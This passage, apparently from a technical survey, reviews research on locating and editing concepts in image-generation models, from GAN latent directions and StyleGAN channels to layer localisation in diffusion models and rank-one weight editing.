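Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, let people supply the concepts. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places, and looked for directions that make limited changes. For a chosen layer *ℓ*, they adjusted a random direction *d* until adding it to the random vector changed that layer's activations as little as possible:

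$$d = \arg\min_{\lVert d \rVert = 1}\;\lVert G_\ell(z + d, y) - G_\ell(z, y)\rVert^2$$

*G<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the part of the generator up to that layer, and *y* is the kind of scene. The researchers also kept the directions for different layers perpendicular to one another. They call these directions layer-selective, although the edit changes the generator's input and the layer only helps to choose the direction.

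Online workers described how 1,280 such directions changed images of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. A regression then used these descriptions to estimate one direction for each word.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether people agree about what a direction does by collecting ten descriptions for each of 600 directions. BLEU, which measures shared wording, was 7.17 for layer-selective directions, 8.24 for GANSpace directions and 8.86 for random ones. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, was 0.393, 0.343 and 0.375 respectively. People thus used more varied words for the layer-selective directions but meant more similar things, though the difference from random directions is small.

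The single-word directions did better. Workers saw a new picture and four edited versions of it, and picked the version that matched a given word. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 39% when the direction came from a different kind of scene, and to 44% when the edit combined two words.

Among the most common words, people recognised 79% of edits to attributes, 64% of edits to objects and 47% of edits to geometry. Nearly all of those attributes concerned colour or light, so the most recognisable directions mainly changed surface appearance. People also recognised "tree" easily, at 80% for cottages and 93% for lakes. But the three wrong options were randomly chosen words, so people would probably also have chosen "tree" for a direction that merely added greenery.

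### The bedroom lamps

A lamp is a demanding test for a single channel because switching it off should also darken the wall beside it. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a network to relight photographs, using pairs of bedroom pictures that differed only in their lighting. To make these pairs, they looked for a suitable channel in a StyleGAN2 that generates bedrooms.

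The researchers picked one generated bedroom in which a lamp lit a wall, and marked the patch of light on the wall instead of the lamp. Using only this annotated image, they set each of 5,120 style channels to zero in turn and kept the one that changed the marked patch most.

Raising this channel brightened lamps realistically, but lowering it often left an unnatural dark patch over the lamp. Cui and colleagues therefore had to reverse half of the pairs to teach the second network to dim lamps, so that it was given the brightened picture and trained to produce the original. The five channels with the largest effect on the wall altered slightly different things, including reflections, the size of the lampshade, the colour temperature and the angle of the light. The same search found a separate channel for light from windows.

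In a picture with two lamps, changing the style channel changed both lamps. The researchers brightened only the left lamp by applying the new value just in the area around it. The lamps normally change together because each style channel in StyleGAN scales a unit's entire map. The joint change is therefore not evidence that the generator fails to distinguish the lamps, and the success of the local edit suggests that it handles them separately.

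David Bau, one of the paper's authors, tells a longer version in talks, according to a listener's account online. The group could not get a text-to-image model to draw an ordinary bedroom with its lamps off, so they turned to the GAN. One unit dimmed the lamps but not the light reflected off the wall. About 20 other units controlled subtler lighting effects, and the group found none that dimmed only one of two lamps. The paper does not mention the failed prompts or the 20 units. The GAN takes no prompt, so the story is not a comparison of prompting and editing on the same model.

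The talks' account of the wall is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the channel had the largest effect of any on light on a wall. Perhaps the channel weakens the reflection without removing it, or the talks describe another channel. One result in the paper is consistent with a partial effect. When Cui and colleagues trained the second network without reversed pairs, it left some reflected light on the ceiling after dimming the lamps.

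The channel seems fairly specific, because window light has its own control and the rest of the room looks much the same in the published examples. However, the researchers measured accuracy only for the second network. Completeness is weaker, because if other units control the reflections, the component for "this lamp is on" is a group of units that includes this channel. The dark patches are also a failure of coherence.

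The channel could also represent something simpler than a lit lamp, such as a bright patch that lights its surroundings. The second network, which learned from the channel's edits, lit up a cat in a photograph when a user marked it for relighting. That photograph was very different from the network's training images, so the result is weak evidence about the generator. A better test would be to increase the channel's value around a pale vase in a generated bedroom.

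### Fine detail that stayed in place

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that when an animal's head moves in StyleGAN2 images, the fur often stays at the same pixel positions. They averaged images generated from slightly different codes. Because the animal moved a little between images, the average should have been evenly blurred, but much of the fur stayed sharp. Late layers therefore do not always add surfaces to objects that earlier layers have placed, since the fur would then move with the head.

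The researchers concluded that coarse features mainly controlled whether fine detail appeared, and had less control over exactly where. The late layers could place detail by pixel position because the image borders, the random noise added at each layer and traces of the pixel grid revealed those positions. For example, if a layer enlarges a 4 by 4 map to 8 by 8 by copying each value, later layers can treat odd and even positions differently. Combined across all scales, such differences give the full coordinates of each pixel.

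StyleGAN3 removes these clues, chiefly by filtering the signals much more carefully. To measure the result, Karras and colleagues compared shifting the generator's input and then drawing the picture with drawing the picture and then shifting it:

$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\log_{10}\frac{I_{max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(t[r_0]; w) - t[g(r_0; w)])^2\right]}$$

Here *g* is the generator, *r*<sub>0</sub> its input array, *t* the shift and *I<sub>max</sub>* the range of pixel values. On loosely cropped faces, a StyleGAN2 baseline scored 15.9 decibels and a version of StyleGAN3 scored 61.7, so the typical error fell from 16% of the pixel range to 0.08%. The realism of still images barely changed, with FIDs of 3.79 and 3.67. Two generators can therefore produce equally good images even though their layers have quite different roles.

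In StyleGAN2, a coarse signal specified roughly where fur should appear, and the late layers filled that area with a pattern partly fixed to the image frame rather than to the animal's surface. An edit that turned the head was therefore incomplete, because the fur detail did not fully turn with it. In StyleGAN3, some units came to encode position along a surface, which lets detail follow the object, although teeth still failed to move correctly when a head turned.

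The tree units for church images are in a layer with an 8 by 8 grid, which is too coarse to hold a pattern of leaves. They could still represent leafy texture, because a coarse unit can specify foliage and later layers can add the leaves.

### How much grid size explains

Whether edits to these GANs change textures or concepts varies across the network. The early layers mostly control layout and pose, the middle layers objects and their parts, and the late layers colour and fine detail. But depth is only a rough guide to what any one feature does. For example, one fairly late channel changes the lightness of hair specifically, a surface property of a recognisable thing, while a middle-layer unit may control only a texture.

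This pattern is partly built into the architecture. Each grid is larger than the one before, so layout has to be set in early layers and fine detail such as skin pores in late ones. A 4 by 4 grid is too coarse to record where individual hairs go. A 3 by 3 convolution reaches only one position in each direction, so the last two layers of the scene generator can move the corner of a room by only a few pixels out of 256.

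Grid size does not explain why the last layers control the colour scheme, since a single number at any depth could make the whole room bluer or change the indoor lighting. It also does not explain why a separate set of layers determines whether the room has a sofa or a bed of similar size. One possible explanation is that mixing regularisation favours layers that can change independently, and late layers can change colour without affecting anything else.

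Mixing regularisation seems to sharpen the division between coarse and fine layers, but it does not seem to be the only cause. When Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN3 without it, pose and spectacles still mostly came from the coarse layers and colouring from the fine ones, but masculine and feminine features did not reliably come from either. Härkönen and colleagues found a similar order in BigGAN, which was also trained without mixing, though its layers seemed more entangled. Even in Progressive GANs, which have no separate style for each layer, the units that match objects are most common in the middle layers.

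All of these generators work from a small grid to a large one, so depth and grid size always change together. Separating their effects requires a generator whose layers all have the same number of positions, such as a diffusion transformer.

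## Which layers of a diffusion model decide objects, styles and facts

In diffusion models, depth and grid size no longer increase together. These models also take prompts, so researchers can test which layers respond to a word such as "tree".

A layer matters for trees if changing something at that layer changes the trees in the image. Experiments that change a whole layer can support this claim, but not the claim that the layer contains a component for trees. Such a component would have to control trees and little else.

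### Different prompts for different layers

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave the prompt "green lizard" to the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion that work on small grids, and "red cube" to those that work on large ones. The model drew a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, it drew a green cube. In both cases, the object came from the small-grid layers' prompt and the colour from the large-grid layers' prompt. The test does not separate shape from texture, because the lizard's outline and scaly skin could both have come from the small-grid layers.

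To measure the effect, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 cross-attention layers, one on an 8 by 8 grid and five each on 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 grids. They made 64 random pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting". They first gave every layer the first prompt of a pair, then switched the layers to the second prompt in stages, starting with the smallest grid in the middle of the network and moving outwards. At each stage, they used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the images with the object, colour and style in each prompt.

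The object followed the second prompt once the small-grid layers received it. The style changed gradually as more layers received it, and the colour changed only when all of them had. Attention showed a similar pattern across 2,000 prompts, with the layers on the two smallest grids attending relatively more to the word for the object and the others attending more to words for its appearance. But a U-Net has large grids at both ends, so working outwards from the middle doesn't show whether colour enters at the start, at the end or at both.

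B-LoRA, a 2024 method for separating the content of a single picture from its style, uses a similar division in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. In the underlying test, which *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) describes, researchers send a second prompt to one block and the original prompt to all the others, then check whether the picture changes to match the second prompt. B-LoRA's experiments linked one block, B2, mainly to content and the next, B3, mainly to style. *Abstract-LoRA* divides content further, using pairs of prompts that change either the person taking a selfie or the background. It associates the person with B2 and the background with B1.

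B-LoRA trains a small correction to the weights of each of its two blocks, so that a user can apply content or style alone. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls this separation coarse, because B-LoRA could not recover what the subject of a stylised picture looked like without the style. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) found that the style correction tends to carry some content, partly because training the two corrections together lets them learn shared features. This mixing is therefore weak evidence about the blocks themselves, but B-LoRA has not shown that either block contains a separable component.

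### Causal tracing

Swapping prompts tests only the layers that read the prompt. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method from research on language models that can test any layer. For the prompt "Apple in Van Gogh Style", it works as follows:

1. Run Stable Diffusion normally and save each layer's activations at every denoising step.
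2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "Van Gogh" and run the model again. The picture no longer follows the prompt.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at every step replace one layer's activations with the saved ones.
4. Use CLIP to score how well the new picture matches the original prompt.

The effect of layer *a<sub>i</sub>* is the improvement over the corrupted picture:

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}(a_i), c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corr}}, c)$$

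Here *c* is the prompt. Faithful and unfaithful pictures had similar scores, so the researchers had to choose the threshold carefully. They asked people to judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute, and set the threshold at the lowest average score among the layers that people judged to work.

The researchers count 70 layers in the U-Net. Many of them could restore the picture on their own, especially in the upsampling half, and which layers could do this differed between objects, styles, colours and actions. The first self-attention layer restored style but none of the other three. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers restored little, although the prompt enters the network through cross-attention.

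Causal tracing tests whether one layer can restore content when every other layer uses a corrupted prompt, whereas ablation tests whether the content survives without that layer. If many layers can each restore the content, it may survive the removal of any one of them.

A restored layer also carries the whole clean picture, so it could bring back a vase by supplying the vase's outline, without having any part that represents vases. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire prompt, restoring some layers still brought the picture close to the original, which supports the idea that restoration partly copies the picture. Copying alone doesn't explain why one layer restores style but not objects, so the differences between attributes are more informative and give evidence that layers matter for different things.

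The result for the text encoder was much simpler. Across its 12 blocks, only the first self-attention layer could restore the picture, and it did so at the last token of the corrupted phrase. Later edits to that layer's weights changed what the model generated, but the same edits to the other self-attention layers failed.

This site worked equally well for objects, styles, colours and actions, so it looks more like a bottleneck that word meanings pass through than a component for any one of these categories. Its position may also matter, because the noise enters just before the first block and a repair there can reach all the later blocks.

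### Sending a few layers another prompt

In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to more models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the same single site in its text encoder. SDXL, which combines two text encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of text encoder, had no such site. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore a picture, and no DeepFloyd layer had a strong effect.

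The researchers therefore switched to LocoGen, which sends a second prompt to a few adjacent cross-attention layers. To locate a style, they give most layers "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and the tested layers the same prompt without the artist. To locate a fact, such as who the British monarch is, they give the tested layers the name of a different person. They then pick the layers where the change most reduces the image's CLIP match with the original style or object, or most increases its match with the new fact.

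Trying only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 54,740 ways to choose three of them but only 68 runs of three in a row. However, the search can't find two distant layers that work together. The table gives the first layer of each model's best run, which is two to five layers long.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
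| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The locations in OpenJourney match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the researchers take this as a sign that location depends more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so it may have inherited the locations.

DeepFloyd was hard to localize with this method too, but for a different reason: the location depended on the prompt rather than on the kind of content. Layers starting at 6 controlled the picture of the British monarch, while those starting at 12 controlled the picture of the US president, so the model apparently has no single location for facts.

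Causal tracing found that most cross-attention layers had little effect, while LocoGen could remove a style by changing two of them. These findings can both be true if the two layers work together, so that removing the artist's name from both removes the style, but restoring only one layer does not bring it back.

Five people checked 132 pairs of pictures for the intended change in style, object or fact, and confirmed it in 92.58% of their judgements. They did not judge whether everything else had stayed the same, so this is evidence that the edits have a causal effect, but not that the effect is specific. In SDXL, the same run of layers controls both styles and facts. LocoGen therefore supports the claim that certain layers matter, but not that they contain a separate component for each kind of content.

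A smaller experiment by Basu and colleagues came closer to finding components. They searched the style layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the units whose activations differed most between prompts that named an artist and prompts that named no style. These units belong to the keys and values that the layer computes from the text. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 units removed the artist's style, though larger edits also damaged the picture.

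The units could still represent something broader than one artist, such as "painting by a famous painter", because the comparison prompts had no style. A better test would be to select units that differ between Van Gogh and Monet, then check whether Monet's style remains after the edit.

### Weights that produce or suppress a concept

A search for the layers that produce a concept will miss any part of the network that suppresses it. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimated how much every single weight contributes in either direction. Let *J*(*c*, *w*) measure how strongly a model with weights *w* produces concept *c*. If a small set *S* of weights becomes zero, giving new weights *w̃*, the change is approximately

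$$J(c, w) - J(c, \tilde{w}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J(c, w)}{\partial w_i}$$

Each term is one weight's score, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute all the scores. To check the approximation, the researchers zeroed 1,000 small random sets of weights and found that the predicted changes correlated well with the actual ones.

They then zeroed the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores for each of ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an image classifier to check 500 new pictures per object. Recognisable English springer spaniels fell from 93.8% of pictures to 1.4%, and churches from 76.2% to 1.6%. The edits were fairly specific, but accuracy on the other nine objects still fell by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 3 points after erasing golf balls to nearly 14 after erasing garbage trucks.

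Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores had the opposite effect. The share of recognisable cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and that of chain saws from 69% to 98.2%. A model may therefore fail to draw an object partly because some weights suppress it, and not only because the model lacks knowledge of the object.

These results don't point to a particular layer, because the procedure limits how many weights it removes from each row of each layer's weight matrix, which spreads the edit across the network. They are compatible with the causal tracing results, since a concept could depend on a small number of weights in many layers.

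The erased objects had not completely disappeared either. Two methods that search for unusual prompts made the edited model draw churches again in 40% and 48% of attempts, and parachutes in 46% and 56%. This may be because *J*, when used for erasing, measured how much the predicted noise changed when the model received the concept's name instead of an empty prompt. High-scoring weights are therefore those that make the model respond to the word "church", so much of its ability to draw one could remain.

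Styles were also partly entangled, since removing Rembrandt's style affected Caravaggio's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some weights contribute to several concepts. They also cite work on language models in which editing layers could change stored facts even when causal tracing had not identified those layers. The layers that matter for a concept may therefore not be the best ones to edit.

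### Layers of diffusion transformers

*StitchEdit* (2026) describes a consistent finding that early layers in diffusion transformers encode the layout of the scene, while later layers concentrate on fine textures and materials. Increasing resolution can't explain this order, because every layer has the same number of positions.

*SplitFlux* (2025) reports an especially clear division between content and style in the blocks of FLUX. The model has 57 blocks, of which the first 19 process text and image in separate streams and the other 38 process them together. The researchers gave some blocks a second prompt, then checked the content with an object detector and the style with a vision-language model.

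| Blocks that received the second prompt | Content followed it | Style followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

Content comes before style, as in the GANs. The first 19 blocks may still use the prompt despite the zeros in the first row, because later blocks could overwrite their effect. The table shows which blocks determine the result when two prompts conflict, but not whether the ten content blocks have separate parts for different objects.

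Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for more specific contents, from individual artists and celebrities to landmarks and animals. They first measured how much each word adds to the image at each layer. For image position *i* and text token *j*, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

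The sum runs over the layer's *H* attention heads, where attn is the attention weight, *v* is the token's value vector and *W<sub>o</sub>* converts it into the layer's output. The sum therefore reflects both how much attention a word receives and how much information it supplies. The researchers averaged the contributions over positions, prompts and random seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest totals.

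They then tested those blocks by giving them a different prompt. When the original prompt was "the Batman walking through a desert", the selected blocks received "a character walking through a desert" instead. In PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, changing the prompt for four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took around 12.

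To check the selection, Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while six blocks chosen by attention lowered it to 0.778. Choosing blocks by attention was nearly as effective and did not require testing every run.

Of the three models studied, SANA concentrated its knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, changing the selected blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Trees are more like animals than like Batman, because trees and animals are both broad categories whose members vary in appearance. Results for famous individuals may therefore overstate how localised knowledge of ordinary objects is.

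Stable Flow, a 2025 editing method, identifies "vital layers" in flow-based transformers and edits a picture by injecting features only into those layers. Successful edits support only the claim that these layers matter.

### Where stereotypes become attached to people

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 connect occupations with gender and race. They generated pairs of pictures from the same random noise, using prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. During the first 30% of denoising, they copied one layer's image-token activations from the second picture's run into the first picture's run. A layer scored highly if this made the first picture look more like the second.

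A few layers stood out, and the researchers call them semantic binding hubs. They chose layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Attention patterns suggested that the early hubs set the overall structure, the middle ones take the attribute from the text and the late ones spread it across the picture. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev had little attention activity, and the researchers hypothesize that it matters through later processing at each position.

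The score can reflect more than gender or race, because two pictures with different prompts may also differ in clothing, hair or background, and copying a whole layer transfers all of these. A useful control would be to repeat the search with pairs that differ in something unrelated to people, such as the colour of a cup. If the same hubs appeared, they would influence the picture in general rather than gender or race specifically.

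The researchers next learned a direction for each hub and shifted the image activations along it to make the people in the pictures more varied. Their fairness score is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one group appears. With two groups, the score is twice the smaller group's share. The gender score in FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.084 to 0.600, so the smaller group's share rose from about 4% to 30%. The race score rose from 0.164 to 0.489.

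In Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score was 0.113 without edits, 0.430 with edits at random layers and 0.597 with edits at the hubs. Editing random layers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that editing the hubs did, and the proportion was similar for race. Editing the hubs works better, but the attribute is not confined to them.

Pushing a layer's activations along a learned direction tests something inside the layer, so it is closer to evidence for a component than copying the whole layer is. But the direction was trained to make the activations and output resemble those of a run with the other prompt, and it could do this by adding gender information that the layer did not normally represent there. The evidence that the edit changes only gender is promising but incomplete. In FLUX.1-dev, scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt fell only slightly after the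 gender edit, but such scores would miss many changes in clothing or setting.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the text features for a neutral prompt quickly became more similar to those for the stereotyped version. When Chen and colleagues changed only the image tokens, the text features moved away from the stereotype. This suggests that text and image reinforce each other during generation, which makes it harder to assign the attribute to one layer.

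FAIRFLOW and *SplitFlux* also seem to disagree about the early part of FLUX. In FAIRFLOW, layer 18 is the strongest site for reading an attribute from the text, but in *SplitFlux* it falls within the blocks where a second prompt had no visible effect. Information may enter at layer 18 in a normal run but be overwritten when later blocks receive a conflicting prompt, which could explain the difference.

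### How late a concept can still enter the picture

A diffusion model uses every layer at every denoising step, so a layer's importance may change during a run. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt for the whole network partway through denoising to study time separately from depth.

For example, a run might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judges whether the finished picture shows an old person. The researchers repeated this for different switching points and 100 random seeds, after excluding seeds that already produced the concept without the switch. Plotting the share of successes at each switching point shows how late in the run the concept can still enter the picture. They tested about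 800 concept-context combinations, using five models.

The prompt had to introduce style, weather, season, time of day and colour early in the run for them to appear in the image. It could usually introduce age and gender until about the middle of the run, and accessories such as glasses until later. In SDXL, accessories still had a 50% chance of appearing when the prompt changed 59% of the way through. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the equivalent point was 47% for accessories and 31% for physical traits. Models trained with flow matching generally fixed attributes sooner.

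This order across denoising steps differs from the order across layers. When different layers received different prompts, colour and style depended on outer or late layers, but here both had to enter early in the run. Late layers can therefore help determine a colour during early denoising steps. It must be clear whether "early" and "late" refer to layers or steps, because a result about one does not carry over to the other.

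How late an object could be added also depended on the scene. In SDXL, researchers could add a cat to a living room at a later step than a horse, and medical scrubs to a hospital scene at a later step than to a street scene. A component for "horse" might work in a field but fail in a living room because the rest of the picture can no longer accommodate a horse. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a component unless researchers also try the edit at an earlier step.

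Removing a concept was harder than adding one, probably because later steps can redraw it. When the prompt changed from naming the concept to omitting it, removal usually stopped working much earlier than addition had.

Choosing the step can be enough for a good edit. Sammani and colleagues compared their method with Stable Flow on 1,760 edited pictures. When they switched at the point with a 70% chance of success, both methods preserved the original about equally well, with CLIP similarities of 0.835 and 0.832. On a measure of whether the picture had changed in the requested direction, their method scored 0.168 and Stable Flow scored 0.063. Their method did not select layers, so an edit can succeed without finding where the concept is located.

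Maps of important layers may therefore depend on which steps researchers studied. LocoGen intervenes on its chosen layers throughout the run, while the FAIRFLOW hubs come from the first 30%. Repeating the FAIRFLOW search later in the run would test whether the same layers still matter once the person's age and gender are largely fixed.

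## Changing a concept by rewriting one layer's weights

Rewriting a layer's weights changes every picture the model generates afterwards, whereas sending a second prompt to a few layers changes only one. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) rewrote one layer of a StyleGAN2 that generates churches, and the model then produced towers with trees growing from their tops. The training photographs probably contained no such towers, so the edit must have combined parts that the generator already had.

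### A layer as a memory

Anderson and Kohonen proposed in 1972 that a matrix can serve as a memory. The memory holds pairs, each with a key *k* that describes a situation and a value *v* that is the response to it. Multiplying the matrix *W* by a key retrieves the value:

$$v_i \approx W k_i$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, adding up one term per pair gives a matrix that retrieves every value exactly:

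$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying this by *k<sub>j</sub>* leaves only *v<sub>j</sub>*, because *k<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*k<sub>j</sub>* is zero whenever *i* ≠ *j*. A matrix with *N* columns can hold *N* pairs this way. If there are more than *N* keys, some cannot be orthogonal to each other, and the best *W* is the one that minimizes the total squared error.

In a convolutional layer, a key is the set of activations at one position of the layer's input, and a value is the pattern that the layer writes around that position. In a layer with 512 input units, 256 output units and 3-by-3 filters, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 2,304. Bau and colleagues found that a single key tends to match similar places in different pictures, so a key roughly represents a context and its value represents what the layer draws there.

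*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that any linear transformation fits this description, so the description alone is not evidence that a layer is organised by concepts. The evidence has to come from which places a key matches and what happens when one entry changes.

### Changing one entry

Suppose that a user wants the key *k* to retrieve a new value *v*. The new matrix *W*′ must satisfy *W*′*k* = *v*, and should otherwise retrieve the old values as accurately as possible. With the old keys as the columns of *K* and the old values as the columns of *V*, the problem is

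$$\min_{W'} \lVert V - W'K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

The original *W* already minimises this error without the constraint, so *WKK*<sup>⊤</sup> = *VK*<sup>⊤</sup>. Let *C* = *KK*<sup>⊤</sup>, a matrix that records how strongly each pair of input units is active together. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

$$W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top = WC + \Lambda k^\top$$

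Multiplying both sides by *C*<sup>−1</sup> gives *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>⊤</sup>. The condition *W*′*k* = *v* then fixes Λ, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The term *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the new value and the value the layer currently retrieves for *k*. The vector *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k* determines which other keys the edit affects. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that *k* retrieves exactly *v*. The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one vector.

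For a small example, let *W* be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself, and let *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). The gap *v* − *Wk* is (−1, 1). If *C* is also the identity,

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now retrieves (0, 1), as intended, and the other key, (0, 1), keeps its old value of (0, 1).

Now suppose that the two input units tend to be active together, so that *C* has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The same edit gives

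$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) still retrieves (0, 1), but the key (0, 1) now retrieves (0.5, 0.5). The edit has therefore changed the value for a context that the user did not choose.

This leak reduces the change to more common contexts. When the second unit is at 1, the best linear guess for the first is 0.5, so (0.5, 1) is a more typical key than (0, 1). The update leaves the value for (0.5, 1) unchanged, whereas an update that ignored *C* would have changed it from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1.5). Averaged over all keys, using *C* reduces the squared disturbance by 25% in this example.

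The formula cannot separate a tree from its colour unless the user's examples do. Suppose the first unit stands for "tree" and the second for "green", and the user selects a green tree, (1, 1), as the context to change. A bare tree, (1, 0), and a green awning, (0, 1), then each receive half of the change. Selecting a bare tree as well would shift the edit towards trees.

### Trees on towers and hats on horses

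Real layers also contain normalisation and other non-linear steps, so the formula is not exact for them. Bau and colleagues kept the formula's direction, *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*, and searched numerically for the Λ that best produced the desired output. In their program, a user copies an object from one generated picture and pastes it into another to specify the new value, then marks a few similar places in other pictures to set the direction. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

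In one example, a user copied a rider's helmet, pasted it onto a horse's head and marked the heads of several other horses. The edited generator put hats on horses of different kinds and in different poses, so the layer's input must have had something in common across those heads. This is evidence that the edit generalizes, but it comes from example pictures, without a count of how often the edit worked.

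The researchers measured two edits to the church generator on 10,000 pictures, one replacing domes with spires and the other replacing them with trees. They used a segmentation network to estimate how many dome pixels had changed to the intended category. They measured how much everything outside the domes had changed with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical pictures.

| Method | Domes to spires: pixels changed correctly | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees: pixels changed correctly | Change elsewhere |
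|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, change limited to the chosen direction | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any change allowed | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Most of the gain in success comes from limiting the edit to one layer, and nearly all of the gain in specificity comes from limiting the edit's direction. The gain in specificity is clearer in an edit that added smiles to faces. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 85.8%, slightly more than the limited edit's 84.4%, but it changed the rest of the face ten times as much. People judged the fine-tuned picture more realistic than the limited edit's in 8.7% of comparisons.

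The measured change outside the domes was small, which suggests that the chosen direction matched domes and little else in these pictures. It might still represent "rounded top against the sky", since few other things in a picture of a church fit that description. The figure for trees also depends on the segmentation network, which may have counted a leafy dome as a tree.

Bau and colleagues compared rank-one editing with switching off units by using both to remove watermarks. The church generator had learned to add text resembling the watermarks on stock photos. In 1,000 images, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that correlated best with the text removed all the middle ones but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks, even though its training target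 was a single picture cleaned by the 30-unit method.

In this layer, a direction gave better control over the content than any set of units the researchers tried. But a watermark is a repetitive surface pattern, so the result may not apply to trees.

The edit that is hardest to explain as a change of texture was made to a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens. In the unedited model, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny table elsewhere in the room. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that were identical except for bright windows, and swapped the bright and dim reflections. After a rank-one change to one layer, adding a window made the table darker. The edit reversed a relation between two distant objects, and a relation can be a semantic component. Only a few published examples support this result, and they don't show whether the relation involves windows specifically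 or any bright area on a wall.

### Rewriting the response to a word

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) next applied the method to language models. In its version, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the key represents a subject, such as a city, and the value leads the model to a fact about it. The entries are narrower than facts as people understand them. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement with its halves reversed, so changing both takes two edits.

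In 2023, Basu and colleagues brought this kind of edit to text-to-image models with DiffQuickFix. Causal tracing had pointed them to the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and they rewrote that layer's output matrix. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they made the key for "Van Gogh" retrieve the value for "painting". For a set of such pairs, the new matrix is

$$W' = \arg\min_{M} \sum_i \lVert M k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M - W \rVert^2$$

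where *λ* sets the penalty for departing from the original weights. With only one pair, the solution simplifies to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{\lambda + k^\top k}$$

This is almost the 2020 update with the identity matrix in place of *C*. It needs no data about which keys occur in practice, but it protects common keys no more than rare ones.

In the church generator, a key described a place in a picture, so the edit changed what the generator draws in that kind of place. A key in DiffQuickFix instead represents a word in the prompt, and editing it changes how the model responds to that word. An edit to "tree" would affect both green and bare trees if the prompt included that word. That generality comes from the word, so it is little evidence of how the image layers represent trees.

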